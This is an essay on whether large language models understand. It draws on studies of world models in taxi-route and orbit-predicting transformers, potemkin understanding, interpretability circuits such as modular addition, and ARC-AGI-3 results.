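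Philosophers who write about understanding mostly agree that it involves something like the first dispatcher's grasp. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces the idea from Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections", to recent work by Jonathan Kvanvig and others. On this view, someone understands a subject to the extent that she grasps how its parts depend on one another. She shows this by coping with new circumstances and working out what would happen if something changed.

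Understanding includes being able to work out answers that nobody has supplied, so the first dispatcher doesn't just know more facts, such as which routes cross the stream. Her colleague could memorise that number 14 takes six minutes longer without the footbridge and still have no idea what would happen if the road bridge closed too. Understanding comes in degrees, and most accounts also require the connections to be real. A dispatcher who thinks a full moon slows the robot down can answer plenty of what-if questions, but she doesn't understand the delays.

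Version A of the robot does surprisingly well by this measure, within a very narrow subject. If an engineer deletes the footbridge from its map, A finds the best detour to every house in town. But it can't work out what would happen if the stream froze or the parcel weighed 40 kilos, and few people would say that it understands bridges.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys arguments over whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) places Bender and Koller, who told the story of the octopus, at the sceptical extreme because they deny that the models understand anything. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis are less absolute, and collect mistakes that they take to reveal a lack of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer conclude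 that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", since a machine's might differ from a person's, but they don't offer a definition of their own.

### Good predictions and a nonsensical law

A list of mistakes doesn't show what a system has failed to grasp, so some researchers have looked for a *world model*, meaning internal states that the system's success depends on and whose relations mirror those in some part of the world.

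In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, on directions for taxi rides in New York. The trained models almost always gave valid directions, but they failed much more often when forced to take detours. The street map that best fitted the models' directions also included streets that don't exist. A system with a real map, such as Version A, can handle any detour.

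Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets, because the history of astronomy offers a clear contrast between predicting and understanding. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems:

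$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The force $F$ between the sun and a planet depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and on the distance $r$ between them. $G$ is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not been trained on, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how well predictions fit. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.)

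They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The new task was to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's values for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its outputs. They did this for five separate samples and got five different laws, including these three:

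$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right), \qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2})).$$

The first and third of these don't involve the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of the failure may come from the test. A heavy planet and a light one at the same distance would orbit in nearly the same way, so nobody could work out the force on a planet from its path alone. The transformer, unlike the comparison program, never received the masses. But the test can't explain the whole failure, because Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do depend on how the masses compare. The law that fitted its outputs was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

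They also ran a test with the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small set of labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they have reached the same board, and often different labels if they have not. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board in a new task.

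This is compatible with the earlier finding that editing Othello-GPT's internal record of the board could change its moves. A network might use such a record to predict moves but not use it when learning something else. The record may also be incomplete. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output whole boards, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

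### A network that computes forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team made three changes to that setup.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the original network each bin as a separate token rather than a number, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to work out distances, and it needs distances to work out gravity. Liu and colleagues therefore began by changing the input to ordinary continuous coordinates.

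This caused small errors to build up from one prediction to the next until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Their second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors.

The network now predicted well, but it still seemed to work as Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and then continuing the curve. Liu and colleagues trained probes to detect various quantities in its activations, and found that it encoded the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly.

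The third change was to let the network use only the last two positions. With nothing else to go on, it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing. The calculation is roughly

$$\text{next} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times (\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. If a body moves along a line from 10 to 12 and no force acts on it, it will be at 14 next. If it turns up at 13.5, a force has held it back by 0.5. To predict the 13.5, the network has to compute something equivalent to the force. The probes bore this out:

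| Positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

These results show that a general-purpose transformer trained only to predict positions can come to represent forces. But Liu and colleagues accept much of the original finding. Newton's model emerged only when they restricted the network to two positions, and the restriction made its long-range predictions less accurate. If researchers had chosen the network that predicted best, they would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

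It is also hard to say how much of the discovery the network made itself. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two, although they describe the restriction as a general assumption that the future depends on the immediate past. They also gave every sun the same gravitational pull. In the original data the suns had different masses, and two positions aren't enough to tell how strongly a particular sun pulls. Liu and colleagues add that their network only represents forces implicitly and doesn't output a law, and that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

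They speculate that a network that has found the underlying mechanism would do better on cases outside its training. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet off course. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix positions from before and after the knock, so its predictions may be wrong for some time. A network that computes the force from the last two positions could be right again almost at once. The second network would have grasped what a planet's movement depends on, rather than only the usual result. The taxi model differs from a driver who knows the streets in much the same way.

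### Correct definitions and failed applications

If a person correctly explained why wheels can't cross a gap, we would assume that she understood. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we shouldn't assume the same of a language model. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake settlements said to have been built to impress visitors.

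Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with a tiny share of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every misunderstanding that people are likely to have. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set that does this a *keystone*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere, in ways that no person who passed would.

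"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed 40% of the time at each of two other tasks, producing an example that met given constraints and editing one as instructed. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

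In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing. This kind of inconsistency varied greatly even among the models of the time, which are now well behind the best.

The weakest step is using a correct definition as the keystone. Many students can recite definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands either. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this by simulating stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But they gave examples to show that people wouldn't make the same mistakes, instead of testing people on the same tasks.

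Mancoridis and colleagues also count some slips as misunderstandings. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but rejected this answer when asked to grade it. The researchers reason that Claude must have misunderstood the concept. Perhaps it did, but it may instead have lost count of the generations, as people who understand cousins sometimes do.

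### Three kinds of understanding inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz think we can learn more by looking at how a model produces its answers. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each based on a different kind of internal mechanism.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and that was strongest only when the input was about the bridge. When they fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore also affects what the model does.

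*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, for instance by linking the pattern for the bridge to one for San Francisco. Some of these links are fixed in the weights, while others change during use, as Othello-GPT's record of the board does.

*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on, so it had apparently memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%.

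The researchers took the network apart to find out what had changed. It had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle, with 113 steps in a full turn. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps and then another 71, which takes it once around the circle and 13 steps further. It combines the two turns, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using standard formulas such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

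With only one circle, 12 and 14 would score almost as well as the right answer, 13. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores well on all of them. The network learned this method only when training penalised large weights, and so penalised keeping the memorised sums.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit functionally meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, since it unifies many facts under a true principle and gives correct answers to new cases. That seems too generous if understanding means grasping what depends on what. The circuit can compute how the answer would change if 55 became 56, but not how it would change if the numbers wrapped around at 100. A pocket calculator also gives correct answers to new sums, and nobody thinks it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network learned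 its method, but this would make no difference to Searle, who argued from the Chinese room that no program is enough for understanding.

Larger models usually combine several mechanisms rather than relying on a single circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 ran several mechanisms in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92, another computed the final digit, 5, and together they produced 95. Beckmann and Queloz call such a model a "motley mix of mechanisms", some of which amount to understanding while others are memorised answers or crude shortcuts. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises are absurd. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

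Psychologists have long found that people make this mistake too. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but think people are distinctive in being able to override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude that we can't tell from a model's success over a wide range of tasks whether it relies on such principles or on many shortcuts, so its success doesn't justify the trust that a person's would.

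### From a failure to a lack of understanding

A model can succeed through shortcuts, and it can also fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone actually does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner rely on this distinction when they warn that both successes and failures can mislead. A success may mislead because the test questions were in the model's training text. GPT-4o's bad rhyme may be a misleading failure. Rhyme depends on how words sound, but the model receives tokens. A person who has never heard speech could likewise understand ABAB and still choose the wrong word.

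People also fail on unfamiliar versions of problems they can solve. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people don't choose the right cards, which are the A and the 7. But most people do choose correctly in a version with the same logical form, where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age and the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are.

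This may show that people understand less than we thought, and rely on a rule about permission where we credited them with a general grasp of logic, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand "if". A similar conclusion would be fair for the taxi model. It must have learned something about New York to give valid directions, but it hadn't learned how the streets connect.

One way to tell whether a model lacked an ability is to see what fixes the failure. If the model succeeds when we ask the question more clearly, with the same weights, it probably had the ability already. If it succeeds only after more training, the training may have created the ability. In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues got better results by training new networks, so they showed that transformers can represent forces accurately, but not that the original network already did.

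The rule isn't perfect, because a clearer question can also give the answer away. If version C plans a route across a gap and an engineer asks whether wheels can cross gaps, C may well correct the plan, but the engineer has done the hardest part by pointing out what mattered. It would be better evidence if she only asked C to check its plan and C noticed on its own that the gap was a problem.

### Games without instructions

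The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, tests whether a system can find a rule that it didn't learn in training. In its early versions, a system gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz wrote in 2025 that this was harder for language models than for people. They suggested that the models had "crystallized" understanding of principles learned in training, but more limited "fluid" understanding, the ability to find new principles during use.

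ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests players on small interactive games without instructions. A player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best score for a leading AI model at the time of release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

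Within six months of the March tests, different models scored higher, showing that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Their scores don't show that the models tested in March already had this ability.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The weights were the same, so many of its failures on the standard harness can't have been due to something missing from the weights. The model may have lost track of what had happened earlier in a game, which would be more like forgetting than failing to understand. One could reply that the second harness supplied part of the ability, in which case the system that plays so well is the model together with its harness.

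These games are better evidence of understanding than a written exam, because a player can hardly do well without finding out what its actions change. Still, a high score doesn't show how a model found the winning moves. It may have worked out how the game's parts depend on one another, or it may have tried many actions and repeated whatever helped. Developers could also have trained it on many similar games, so that the new rules were of a familiar kind.

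A researcher could separate some of these possibilities by changing one rule after the model had learned a game. Before the model made another move, the researcher would describe the change and ask what each control would now do. The model could not rely on trial and error, because it would not yet have played under the new rule. The same test would suit version C. An engineer could tell it that the stream will freeze tonight, then ask which of tomorrow's deliveries no longer need a bridge and what parcel weight would change the answer.
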